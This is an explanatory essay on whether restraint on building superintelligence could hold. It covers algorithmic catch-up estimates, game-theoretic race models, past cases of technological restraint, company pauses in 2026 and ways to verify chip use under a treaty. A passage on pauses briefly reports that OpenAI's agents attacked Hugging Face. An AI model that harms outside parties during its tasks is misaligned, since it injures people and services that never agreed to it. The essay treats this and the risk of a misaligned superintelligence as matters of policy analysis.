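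Some of the apparent progress also comes from imitation. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called *distillation*. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and took about 3% of the computation. Estimates usually include the computation for the small model but not the large one, so the saving looks like algorithmic progress. A hidden project could save this much if it had a strong model to learn from. But according to the review, distillation doesn't increase the capabilities a developer can reach with the same maximum budget. So even if the 60-fold rate is right, it is a much better guide to how fast a project could approach the frontier than to how far superintelligence is beyond it.

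The review's best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. At 10-fold, a project with 10% of the frontier's computation catches up in one year and a project with 1% in two. Across the interval, the project with 10% needs between seven months and 3.3 years. The author admits that the guess could change from one day to the next, and cites an objection from the researcher Parker Whitfill that applies more strongly to the older statistical estimates than to this guess. Those estimates rest on the assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Developers' methods actually differ, so true progress could be up to nine times slower than one of the estimates suggests, or it could be faster.

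Estimates from 2026 of how fast the requirement falls still differ widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2-fold to 6-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses 3.2-fold, with a 90% interval from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. That figure is the yearly fall in the cost of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a hard science test, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware, so it is only indirect evidence about training. It is reasonable to believe that the requirement has fallen several-fold each year, but a more precise figure would be a guess, and the choice of figure can change the catch-up time from four years to one.

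### Whether small projects share in the gains

The catch-up formula assumes that a better method saves everyone the same proportion of computation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The 2024 estimate implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and they looked for the inventions responsible. They trained small language models, changing one component at a time, and measured how much more computation a model needed to do equally well without each improvement. Together, the improvements they tested increased efficiency by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for the changes they couldn't test brought the total factor to less than 100.

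They then compared a modern transformer with the earlier LSTM design at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a low level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. They extrapolated this trend to the computation that developers typically used for notable models in 2023, and estimated a 352-fold gain from the switch to early transformers. Developers also learned to divide their computation better between larger models and more data, which gave a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues can explain. They can explain a total gain of about 3,360-fold, and the older estimate is 6.5 times as large.

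A developer with very little computation gained far less from the same inventions. At 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have become only 20 times more efficient over the whole period, which is less than the improvement in chips over a decade. If this pattern continues, small projects will catch up more slowly than the formula implies. A limit on computation would also slow algorithmic progress, partly because some methods work only at large scale and developers can't recognise them without trying them at that scale.

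*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a formula to show how strong this effect could be. Let *T* be training computation and *A* the quality of the algorithms. Researchers usually assume that capability is *A* × *T*, so every doubling of *A* halves the computation needed to reach a given capability, without limit. In the paper's extreme alternative, capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*. Suppose a project has 100 units of computation and algorithms of quality 50. Its capability is 50 × 100, or 5,000. Raising *A* to 100 doubles capability to 10,000, but further improvements to the algorithms don't help, because min(*A*, *T*) can't exceed the project's 100 units of computation. No project with fewer than 100 units could reach 10,000, however good its algorithms.

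Real AI is surely not this extreme, and there are several reasons to be cautious about Gundlach and colleagues' result. Their LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so they extrapolate by about five orders of magnitude to reach the scale that matters. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also tested for an effect of scale and found it negligible, although its statistical method was not well suited to detecting one. Epoch AI thinks that much of the progress came from better data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test, and notes that models recently improved a lot in a year when training computation barely grew. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that gains at the frontier came mostly from more computation, which agrees with Gundlach and colleagues, but it also finds that technical progress had its largest effects on models below the frontier.

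*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* itself raises another explanation for the pattern. Developers had more computation every year, so they looked for methods that would use it. Under a strict limit on computation, they would have good reason to look for methods that work well on small machines. Evidence from a period when computation was plentiful can't show how successful they would be.

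### A new paradigm

All these estimates describe gradual improvement in one family of methods. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, doubts that these methods will lead to AGI. In 2025 he wrote that progress towards AGI depends on researchers who experiment with toy models and publish what they find. Once they have found and developed the right approach, he expects tens of thousands of actors around the world to be able to train a superintelligence from scratch.

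If Byrnes is right, catch-up times are mostly irrelevant. A discovery that cut the required computation ten-thousandfold would do in one step what takes almost nine years at the 8-month rate. Controlling chips would then achieve little, as some critics of Plan A object. The human brain is some evidence that such a discovery is possible, since it learns what it knows while using about as much power as a dim light bulb. But its efficiency may depend on hardware very unlike a computer chip.

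Defenders of Plan A reply that such discoveries have been rare. People have thought about brain-like designs for decades without getting one to work nearly as well as the leading models, and a halt would not obviously speed up the search. One defender estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computation, close to the figure from Gundlach and colleagues. On this view, a small group might have the decisive idea but would still need a large data centre to test it and benefit from it.

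The findings of Gundlach and colleagues only partly support that reply. A single change of design, from the LSTM to the transformer, accounts for 72% of the progress they can explain. Progress therefore seems to come in occasional large jumps, as Byrnes expects, even though the last jump mainly helped people with a lot of computation. Nobody can yet know whether the next jump will do the same, because the method behind it hasn't been invented.

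The disagreement matters more the longer a halt has to last. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that somebody finds and publishes a cheap way to build superintelligence. Over a five-year halt the chance is about 10%, which a government might accept if the alternative was worse. Over fifty years it is about 64%. So someone who defends the argument on the "within years" reading can ignore Byrnes almost completely, but someone who wants restraint to last several generations has to explain why no such method exists or how to stop people from looking for it.

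### Released and stolen models

Copying a model's weights takes no algorithmic progress, so an actor who can get them catches up as soon as the developer releases them or someone steals them. Pilz and colleagues stress that a release is irreversible. Once a company has published the weights, it can no longer refuse dangerous requests or withdraw the model, as it could if it only sold access through its own servers. Pilz and colleagues also expect rival companies, governments and possibly large terrorist groups to try to steal the weights of the most capable models.

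The delay can be short. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within a few months, apparently with less training computation, and published the weights. Epoch AI thinks distillation may have helped, along with the general pace of progress. The gaps between companies at the frontier are similar. Ho and colleagues found in December 2025 that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale, while the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, which works out to a spread of between four and five months.

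These short delays are weaker evidence about P2 than they might seem, because someone who downloads a model gets that model but not the ability to build a stronger one. While companies compete, a stronger one soon follows, and the public stays a few months or a year behind. If the leaders halted, they would have no newer weights to release, and published models alone would never take anyone past that point. A hidden project would still get a good start from the best published model, which it could train further, use for distillation or use to help with research.

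Theft would matter most if somebody had built a superintelligence. Until then, a thief can only catch up with the developer. But a thief who stole the weights of a superintelligence would have one immediately, without the skill to build it or any understanding of how its developers kept it safe. The thief would still need enough chips to run it, which might exclude individuals but not a government.

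### Whether the cost stops falling

If past trends continue, every capability will eventually become cheap. *The Closing Window* warns that if algorithmic progress doesn't slow, a single consumer graphics card might one day be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. P2 would then be true in its strongest form, since millions of people own such a card.

However, the cost of superintelligence could level off well above that. If the best methods work only at large scale, better algorithms can't reduce the computation needed below a certain amount, as in the formula with the minimum. Data could also set a minimum cost. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on it, including on simulated environments in which models practise tasks. A group with little money couldn't pay for that, though it might steal the results. The price of chips also depends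 on whether a few companies keep improving them. A treaty could stop those improvements, and people who wanted chips for a forbidden project would then have to pay for secrecy as well.

Past examples of falling costs are weaker evidence against a floor on the cost of building superintelligence than they seem. Image classifiers and models like GPT-3 became cheap after somebody had built them, when thousands of people were studying how they worked and nobody was trying to stop the work. If no one had built a superintelligence, researchers would have no working example to study, and an effective restraint would keep large numbers of people from working on the problem freely.

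Together, the evidence makes it likely that within a few decades several governments and large companies could build whatever only the leader can build now, unless restraint also slows research. It does not show that everyone could. If thousands of groups can build a superintelligence, P4 needs little more support, because almost any restraint will miss one of them, and P3 needs only one reckless or mistaken group among the thousands. If the cost levels off at, say, $10 billion, the number of possible builders might stay in the dozens, and each would be large and well known, with a lot to lose. One of them could still build a superintelligence, but their number alone would not show that somebody would. The argument would also need a reason to think that one of these particular governments or companies would want to.

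## Whether competition would force someone to build it

Competition is the usual reason given for P3, the premise that some of those who can build superintelligence will want to. A government might prefer a world without superintelligence and still build it because it fears that a rival will do so first. If that fear is strong enough, P3 holds even when nobody likes the probable result.

### How competition selects technologies

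In 2015, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, published a general account of this pressure, which he called military–economic adaptationism. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argues that military and economic competition forces people to adopt new technology. He is answering a saying in the history of technology, that technology merely opens a door and doesn't force anyone through it. If one group adopts a technology that gives it an advantage, the others can ignore it for a while, but eventually they either adopt it too or lose their resources to that group. This can happen even if every group preferred the old way of life.

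The competition works at several levels. An inventor can build whatever he likes in his workshop. To spread his invention he needs money, so it has to survive economic competition, and the society that uses it has to survive its neighbours. Wars are rare, but Dafoe argues that people anticipate them. He compares this to aircraft design, where engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building planes and watching them crash. Similarly, a government can imagine losing a war and adopt a weapon before anyone attacks.

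His main example is Japan, where, in his telling, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until Japan had lost the technology. That lasted about two hundred years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and said he would return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. The Japanese had made a real choice about firearms, but it lasted only as long as stronger countries left them alone.

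Dafoe's account describes whole societies over long periods. Historians who study a single invention closely mostly find people arguing and making choices, and he accepts that each description can be right at its own scale. So the account might imply that a useful technology will spread within a century without implying that any particular company has to build it this year. Competitive pressure also varies. Being an island helped Japan hold out, and Dafoe says military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although the fear of losing ground to an adversary still influences domestic politics. Milner and Solstad similarly argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that the structure of the international system affects the strength of this motive. P3 is therefore more plausible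 when states feel threatened.

The technology also has to benefit the group that adopts it, as guns and steamships did. A misaligned superintelligence that killed its builders would not, and it would leave no successful society for others to copy. Competition could still lead someone to build it by mistake, because leaders act on the advantage they expect to gain. The mistake would be easy to make, since each weaker system on the way to superintelligence brings its owner money and power, and a company that wanted to stop just before the dangerous one would have to identify it in advance.

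Dafoe's mechanism mainly explains how a technology spreads from its first users to everyone else. Japan gave way to steamships that already existed, but the first builder of superintelligence would have to act out of fear of something no rival had yet. His account is therefore better evidence that rivals will match each other's progress than that one of them will go on to build superintelligence.

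### A race between two countries

Carlsmith examines the last step with a simple case. Two countries can each rush to build superintelligence or wait, and each believes it is the more careful of the two. Each expects a 50% risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first and a 60% risk if its rival does. Each also expects that, if humanity survives, the world order will suit whichever country built first. If neither rushes, the eventual risk of extinction is 10%, and the two countries share the future on terms somewhere between what each would prefer.

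Carlsmith does not put values on these world orders, but invented ones make the reasoning easier to check. In this example, each country values its own order at 1, a shared order at 0.7, its rival's order at 0.3 and extinction at 0, and the two are equally likely to be first if both rush.

- A country that rushes alone can expect 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
- A country that waits while its rival rushes can expect 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.
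- If both rush, each can expect the average of those two figures, which is 0.31.
- If both wait, each can expect 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Country waits** | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| **Country rushes** | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Each country does better by matching its rival, whether the rival rushes (0.31 for rushing against 0.12 for waiting) or waits (0.63 for waiting against 0.50 for rushing). Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Both countries waiting and both countries rushing are stable outcomes, because in either case neither country gains by changing its choice alone.

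People more often describe AI development as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither defected. The example becomes one if the value of the shared order is between about 0.34 and 0.56. Against a rival that waits, rushing yields 0.5 and waiting yields 0.9 times that value, so below about 0.56 each country does better by rushing whatever the other does. Below about 0.34, the countries would rather race than both wait, so neither would want a treaty.

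These numbers more naturally lead to a stag hunt than to the dilemma. A coin toss between a country's own order and its rival's would be worth 0.65, so the dilemma arises only if the country thinks sharing the future is clearly worse than that coin toss. It might think so if it expected the rival to exploit the shared order and take over later.

Even in a stag hunt, waiting requires trust. With the original values, a country should wait only if it thinks its rival is at least 59% likely to wait. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can therefore be self-fulfilling. If each government announces that the other will obviously cheat, both will rush.

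The trust needed depends heavily on how much each side dislikes the other's vision of the future. If a country valued its rival's order at 0.8 and a shared order at 0.9, a 23% chance that the rival would wait would be enough. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts suggests that any group that aligned a superintelligence would have a similar chance of creating something wonderful with it. The friends she argues with reply that a foolish or hostile winner might make its current values permanent. Carlsmith gives this reply some weight, since he thinks concern about permanent authoritarian rule is too serious to ignore.

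Beliefs about the risk matter at least as much. Suppose a government accepts the other figures but puts the risk from building superintelligence at 20% instead of 50%. Rushing against a rival that waits would then yield 0.8, compared with 0.63 from waiting, and rushing comes out ahead for any risk estimate below 37%. Carlsmith points out that an actor who doesn't believe in the danger may rush whatever the others do, and may not want an agreement under which everyone slows down. His game can also favour caution more strongly than a stag hunt does. If two racing projects are more dangerous than one, a country might do best to wait even while its rival rushes. With the original values, this would require a race to raise the risk of extinction above about 82%.

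Grace uses a different game and reaches a similar result. Two players can each build or pass. A player who builds loses one unit, and one who builds alone takes ten units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is some chance of a catastrophe, in which case both players lose ten units instead. Grace works the game out for a 50% chance and finds a stag hunt. Repeating the calculation for other probabilities shows that building is always best if the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, and passing is always best if it is above 90%. Between those figures, each player does best by copying the other. She stresses that the payoffs are made up, and that human extinction is far more than ten times as bad as paying for a research programme. If the loss from a catastrophe is larger, a smaller probability is enough to make building alone a bad idea.

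She also built a more detailed model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one case, the rival puts everything into speed, an unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the first side would give up a 50% chance of winning by working only on safety. In the model, the first side should still work only on safety, contrary to intuition, because half the benefit of that work reaches the rival, whose AI then becomes safer than either side's would have been in a race. Grace doesn't claim that the model is accurate. She argues that the best policy depends on details that the word "race" leaves out.

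### What changes with more builders

Now suppose that 100 actors, rather than two countries, can build superintelligence, and that each will abstain with probability 0.99, independently of the rest. The probability that all of them abstain is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 10 actors it would be about 90%, and with 1,000 it would be about one in 23,000. For all 100 to abstain with 90% probability, each would have to abstain with a probability of about 99.9%. Diffusion (P2) therefore strengthens P3 even if people become no more reckless.

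The calculation also understates the problem, because each actor can do it too. In the two-country example, waiting made sense only if the rival was at least 59% likely to wait. An actor that treats any other builder as it would treat that rival needs at least a 59% chance that *all* the others will abstain. If each of them abstains with probability 0.99, the chance falls below 59% once there are more than about fifty of them. Each actor then has a reason to build, so 0.99 was too optimistic.

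But independence is a strong assumption. Governments copy one another, belong to the same alliances and respond to the same evidence. If 100 actors always made the same decision, the chance that all of them would abstain would be 99%, the same as for one. Real cases lie between the two extremes, which is why shared norms can matter more than an improvement in any one government's judgement. A few powerful states might also prevent weaker ones from building, though whether they could keep doing so is a question about P4.

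A larger group is also more likely to include someone who badly underestimates the danger. Suppose the true risk of building is 50%, but 5% of actors mistakenly put it below 37%, where rushing seemed best even against a rival that waits. With ten independent actors, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 40%, and with a hundred it is over 99%. P3 can therefore be true even if every rational and well-informed government would prefer to wait. Competition makes P3 more likely, but disagreement about the risk is enough if many actors can build.

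### Technologies that people left alone

These calculations assume that each actor weighs costs and benefits in isolation. Grace looks instead at the history of technology, and argues that people leave most possible technologies unbuilt, including some valuable ones. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the disease killed about half a million people worldwide each year. She also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

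*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects cases closer to military competition. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust. Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the design stage. States began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

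Maas thinks such lists are probably too short. People remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, and pay less attention to weapons that were never built. When a state does give up a technology, observers also tend to conclude afterwards that the technology could never have worked. But such lists can also overstate restraint. A bomb of that size would have had little military use that smaller ones didn't already serve, and costs as well as risks ended work on nuclear-powered aircraft. Maas finds only a few cases in which moral concern, treaty commitments or public pressure seems to have been the real cause. Those few are the most relevant to P3, because in the others states may have had little temptation to build.

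AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which an actor could expect to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws on case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Geoengineering, which means deliberately changing the climate to offset global warming, is the most valuable case. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that it would be worth between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

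In one respect, restraint was harder in these cases than it would be with superintelligence, because the decision-makers would not have suffered the harms themselves. A government that built a misaligned superintelligence would die with everyone else, so self-interest should support restraint, at least among those who believe in the danger. But a company that builds a better AI keeps much of the gain, whereas the gains from geoengineering would be spread across the world, and a country that tried it alone would take most of the blame.

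The five technologies below differ in how much they offered, how easily outsiders could see what was going on, and whether anyone broke ranks.

| Technology | Usefulness to its owner | Visibility | Who broke ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very high, since they deter attack even by a stronger state | High: large plants and detectable tests | Nine states now have them |
| Biological weapons | Limited, since they are hard to aim and may infect the user's own side | Low: the laboratories resemble medical ones | The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after signing the 1972 ban |
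| Chemical weapons | Moderate against civilians, low against a well-equipped army | Low in production, high in use | Syria used them after joining the ban in 2013 |
| Human cloning | Low | Low unless someone announces it | Nobody, as far as anyone has confirmed |
| Germline editing (heritable changes to human genes) | Possibly high, but only over generations | Low unless someone announces it | One scientist in China, whom a court sent to prison |

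Restraint worked best where there was little to gain. Governments would gain almost nothing from cloning a person, so the lack of any confirmed case is weak evidence of how they would treat something they badly wanted. Germline editing is better evidence. Grace points out that countries have barely pursued it, even though it could make them more competitive and no agreement required them all to hold back. The norm against it also survived the one known violation. A scientist used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on embryos that became babies, China imprisoned him, and other laboratories did not rush to copy him.

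Nuclear weapons come closest to superintelligence in usefulness. Most states that started or considered a nuclear weapons programme gave it up, which is impressive by the standard of arms control. Several did so partly because an ally with nuclear weapons protected them. But several other states went ahead, and restraint on superintelligence would fail if even one builder did. The ban on biological weapons worked less well than their low military value would suggest, because the Soviet Union signed it and then violated it on an enormous scale, partly because it suspected that the United States was cheating too.

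Superintelligence would appear at least as useful as nuclear weapons to anyone who expected to control it. Most of the historical evidence therefore suggests that many actors could be persuaded to hold back but some would not be, which is enough for P3 to hold. The main reason for doubt is that no earlier technology threatened to kill the people who built it. If that danger became as obvious as the danger of eating sand (Grace's comparison), people who knew the facts would avoid it without a treaty.

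Maas does not expect restraint on AI to be easy. He says that past programmes were easier to stop when they needed many years of work before producing anything useful, when a single institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. In 2022 he thought these features were absent or weaker in AI. Companies still don't have to wait many years for useful results, and they earn large sums from each generation of models. Public dislike of AI may have begun to grow, judging by polling from the organisers of the Statement on Superintelligence.

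### Pauses and pacing in 2026

The behaviour of AI companies is more direct evidence, though it covers only a short time. In August 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, demanding that they stop development as they had promised. In the letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Sanders quotes Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause whenever its ability to build stronger models outran its safety procedures. He also quotes 2025 statements by Meta and OpenAI that they would halt development if a system reached a critical level of risk without adequate safeguards.

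Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Carlsmith distinguishes between "burning a lead", where a company slows down but stays ahead, and "dropping out of the race", where it stops even though others will overtake it. The new policy doesn't require Anthropic to drop out, as the old pledge could have. Dafoe's account would predict this change from a company under competitive pressure, and it is good evidence that a promise made when a danger seems remote may not last until the danger is close.

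OpenAI's conduct is some evidence against this. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. At about the same time, it was restricting access to Astra, a new model that it thought might have reached its critical threshold. Mowshowitz approved of these precautions but noted that OpenAI had no interest in an extended pause and still meant to release Astra soon. The company began releasing it in early September. Later that month, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI again paused the training of its latest models and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

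These pauses refute the claim that a company in a close race can never stop, but they are much weaker evidence that it would hold back for long. OpenAI stopped after its own systems had done visible harm, so it had legal and commercial reasons to act as well as concern about extinction. It probably lost little ground during the two-week pause. The later pause had a condition instead of an end date, which makes it more like the halts that MIRI and the Future of Life Institute propose, but OpenAI itself would decide when it had met the condition. Neither pause shows what OpenAI would do if a competitor was about to overtake it and nothing had yet gone wrong. Still, Grace warns against assuming that a delay is worthless because it cannot last for ever, and OpenAI now has experience of stopping that it could use again.

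In the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, employees of leading AI companies and outside experts ask companies and governments to develop the ability to slow AI down later if they need to, rather than to pause it. Dean Ball, who signed the letter, says most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, also signed, although he puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at roughly 40%. Believing in the danger evidently doesn't make everyone leave the industry, perhaps because some of them hope to make the result safer.

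Mowshowitz quotes two people who disagree about whether the leading AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond says the leading American companies feel locked into a prisoner's dilemma with each other and, to a lesser extent, with China. He wants the government to exempt them from competition law so that they can share safety practices and enforce coordinated delays. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, denies that it is a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks the situation has become so dangerous that nobody at a leading company should be working on more capable models, and that each company that stops makes it easier for the others to follow. He accepts that this conclusion depends on how great the danger is. Mowshowitz does not yet agree that stopping alone is rational, but says he had become much less confident in that position within two weeks.

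The two-country example helps show where Hammond and Irving disagree. If companies put the risk of building superintelligence at 10%, Hammond's description fits, and they need someone to change the incentives. If they put it at 50%, Irving may be right that one company stopping would lead others to stop, provided they trust each other enough. Amodei's call in September for companies to slow down together suggests that he, at least, did not expect a company acting alone to be enough. Within one country, the government can also decide by law whether companies may proceed. Carlsmith would require companies to show an independent regulator that their next system is safe, in at least as much detail as nuclear plant operators and airlines must provide, and would make it illegal to go ahead without approval.

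No government can do that for both the United States and China. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two had agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and planned a channel for reporting AI incidents. Talking does not commit either side to slow down, but in a stag hunt it can change what is rational, because each government's decision depends on what it expects the other to do. Americans often argue that the United States would slow down if only China would. Grace noticed in 2022 that this gives China an unusual opportunity, because if the argument is sincere, China could propose a joint slowdown and expect the United States to accept. The same reasoning applies in the other direction. If either government rejected a slowdown it could verify, it would probably be because it doubted the danger or believed it could win.

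## Whether restraint could be made to last

Two governments that can check on each other have less reason to race, and a treaty that allows such checks might keep anyone from building superintelligence for a long time. P4, the premise that no restraint stops everyone forever, implies that even the best treaty would eventually fail. But a recurring danger doesn't make failure certain if the danger shrinks fast enough, as Ord's figures for existential risk showed. P4 therefore depends on how quickly the risk of a treaty breaking down could decline.

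### What it takes for restraint never to fail

The *annual failure risk* is the probability that restraint breaks down in a given year, if it has held until then. At a constant 2%, the chance that restraint lasts 50 years is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, and the chance that it lasts for ever is zero. Now suppose the risk starts at 2% and falls each year by 5% of its current value, to 1.9%, then 1.805%, and so on. The chance that restraint never fails is then

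(1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.019) × (1 − 0.01805) × … ≈ 0.67

Restraint could fail in any year in both cases, but it is certain to fail eventually only in the first. The difference lies in the sum of the annual risks over all future years. Failure is certain in the long run if that sum grows without limit, but restraint has some chance of lasting for ever if the sum is finite and no single year's risk is 100%. In the second case the sum is 0.02/0.05, or 0.4.

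| How the risk changes after starting at 2% | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 5% of its value each year | 1% | 0 |
| Stays constant | 36% | 0 |
| Falls by 1% of its value each year | 45% | 13% |
| Falls by 5% of its value each year | 69% | 67% |

Restraint may not last forever even if its yearly risk of failure keeps falling. If the risk is 2% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of that first-year risk in the third, and so on, the yearly risks add up without limit and restraint eventually fails. It would still have an 86% chance of surviving its first thousand years. A risk that levels off at 0.1% a year also guarantees eventual failure, but leaves a 90% chance of getting through any given century.

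P4 is therefore easiest to defend in its least important form, the claim that restraint will fail eventually. That claim holds if the annual risk of failure never drops below some level above zero, however low, and a small permanent chance of war or revolution would be enough to ensure this. The claim that restraint will fail within a few decades requires an annual risk of at least a few per cent that doesn't fall much.

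Nobody will know how sturdy a treaty is when governments sign it. Suppose it is equally likely to be weak, with a 10% annual risk of collapse, or strong, with a 0.5% risk. The average risk in the first year is 5.25%. If the treaty survives for 20 years, it is 88% likely to be strong, and the average risk has dropped to 1.6%, although the treaty itself hasn't changed. This effect alone is enough to make the early years the most dangerous. Whether the treaty itself also becomes safer depends on how well governments can find chips, inspect them, detect secret work and keep one another from withdrawing.

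### Finding the chips

Hardware is the easiest part to control. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise an interview about Plan A, roughly 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare. The first inspection equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Each country would regulate its own companies and the others would check the results, so the plan doesn't need a world regulator.

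Someone might try to train a leading model without AI chips by linking ordinary devices together. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), Scott Alexander reports Plan A's estimate that this would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Even the Chinese government couldn't recruit that many in secret. The largest training run so far on machines in scattered locations used AI chips and still reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that anyone who attempted distributed training during a halt would be very unlikely to keep it secret.

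This margin shrinks with time. If training methods became ten times more efficient, the same run would take only 0.5% to 1% of the world's devices. At current growth rates, the computing power of newly made consumer devices will also double by the mid-2030s. Plan A proposes capping production at about that point, or having manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI. Governments can keep the risk from hardware low only if they keep tightening the rules.

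### Checking what known chips are doing

An inspector who has found a data centre still has to tell whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. One method relies on how much data the racks of chips need to exchange. A rack that answers questions sends and receives only a few megabytes per second, while racks that train a model together keep exchanging updates to all its weights. Inspectors could remove the fast network between racks and limit each rack to 10 megabytes per second. An update to a trillion weights, at one byte each, would then take 100,000 seconds, or more than a day, and an ordinary training run needs a great many updates.

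Developers have found ways to train with far less communication between machines, by compressing the updates and sending them less often. One team used such a method to train a model with 72 billion weights. A rough extrapolation from that run suggests that a limit on communication would slow a cheater only about tenfold, while inspectors would want a slowdown closer to a thousandfold. But the run used only about 20 groups of machines, and nobody has published a test with the thousands of groups that a leading model would need.

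A second method is to record everything that enters and leaves the racks, pick some of the computations at random, and repeat them on a separate machine to see whether the declared program gives the same answers. Even if inspectors repeat only one computation in a thousand, someone who runs 5,000 undeclared ones has less than a 1% chance of escaping notice.

A machine the inspectors trust might leak the developer's secrets. A very slow connection would protect the model, since copying a trillion bytes at one kilobit per second takes about 250 years, but a new algorithm may fit on a few pages and could still leak. Cryptographers can prove that a computation was correct without revealing how it works, though in one small experiment a proof took more than a million times as long as the computation. The method might still be practical if inspectors asked for proofs of only a tiny random sample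 of the computations.

The necessary equipment is still at an early stage, and Alexander expects inspectors may have to start with cruder devices that simply switch the chips off. Verification would then be weakest at the start of a deal and improve as engineers fixed its faults, as lasting restraint requires.

### How long a hidden project would need

The most detailed model of cheating is Plan A's. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to produce an AI that gave its owner a decisive advantage. The supplement on covert projects considers the case where China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and does it competently. It estimates with 80% confidence that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous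 evidence.

In the version of the scenario where China cheats, its hidden site has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips. The world has about 200 million, roughly half of them used for AI research. One reader calculated from the model that the site would reach superintelligence in about 2044, and asked why it should take more than ten years to do what the open race would have done in about one. The authors answered that computing power drives most progress and that the hidden site would have very little of it.

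The catch-up formula gives a rough check on that answer. The site has about a two-hundredth of the computing power that the rest of the world uses for AI research. If the computation needed for a given capability kept halving every 8 months, the site would take about 5 years to reach the level at which everyone else had paused. At the tenfold yearly improvement that Epoch AI considers most likely, it would take 2.3 years. Superintelligence would take longer, but the model's figure of more than a decade evidently depends on the deal slowing algorithmic progress as well as tracking chips.

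This is also where critics find the model weakest. Because Plan A would make all AI research public, the hidden site would learn of every advance. The authors reply that the plan relies on computing power, which leaves fewer advances to copy. This is a good reply if regulators can tell which research to hold back. One critic expects them to struggle with papers that present a better training method as a minor improvement for users. Another points out that, by a common estimate, the human brain performs about as many operations per second as one of these chips. The hidden site would therefore have plenty of hardware if somebody made the kind of discovery that Byrnes expects and Plan A's defenders consider rare.

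The result also depends on when the deal begins. The authors would worry much more about covert projects if it began after AI had automated most research coding, because the hidden site would then start with AI researchers of its own. Amodei claimed in September 2026 that AI had already begun to speed up its own development, so there may not be much time left to begin a deal before that point. The authors say they remain very uncertain about the model and that members of their team had different intuitions about it.

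A longer project also gives inspectors more chances to find it. Suppose that defectors, satellites and spies together have a 20% chance each year of exposing a hidden site. A project that needs two years has a 64% chance of finishing undetected, while one that needs ten has an 11% chance. Some supporters of a stricter halt think spies would have a more than 70% chance of finding a secret project. Plan A predicts that by 2040 better lie detectors and inspection equipment would make governments very confident that no such project existed.

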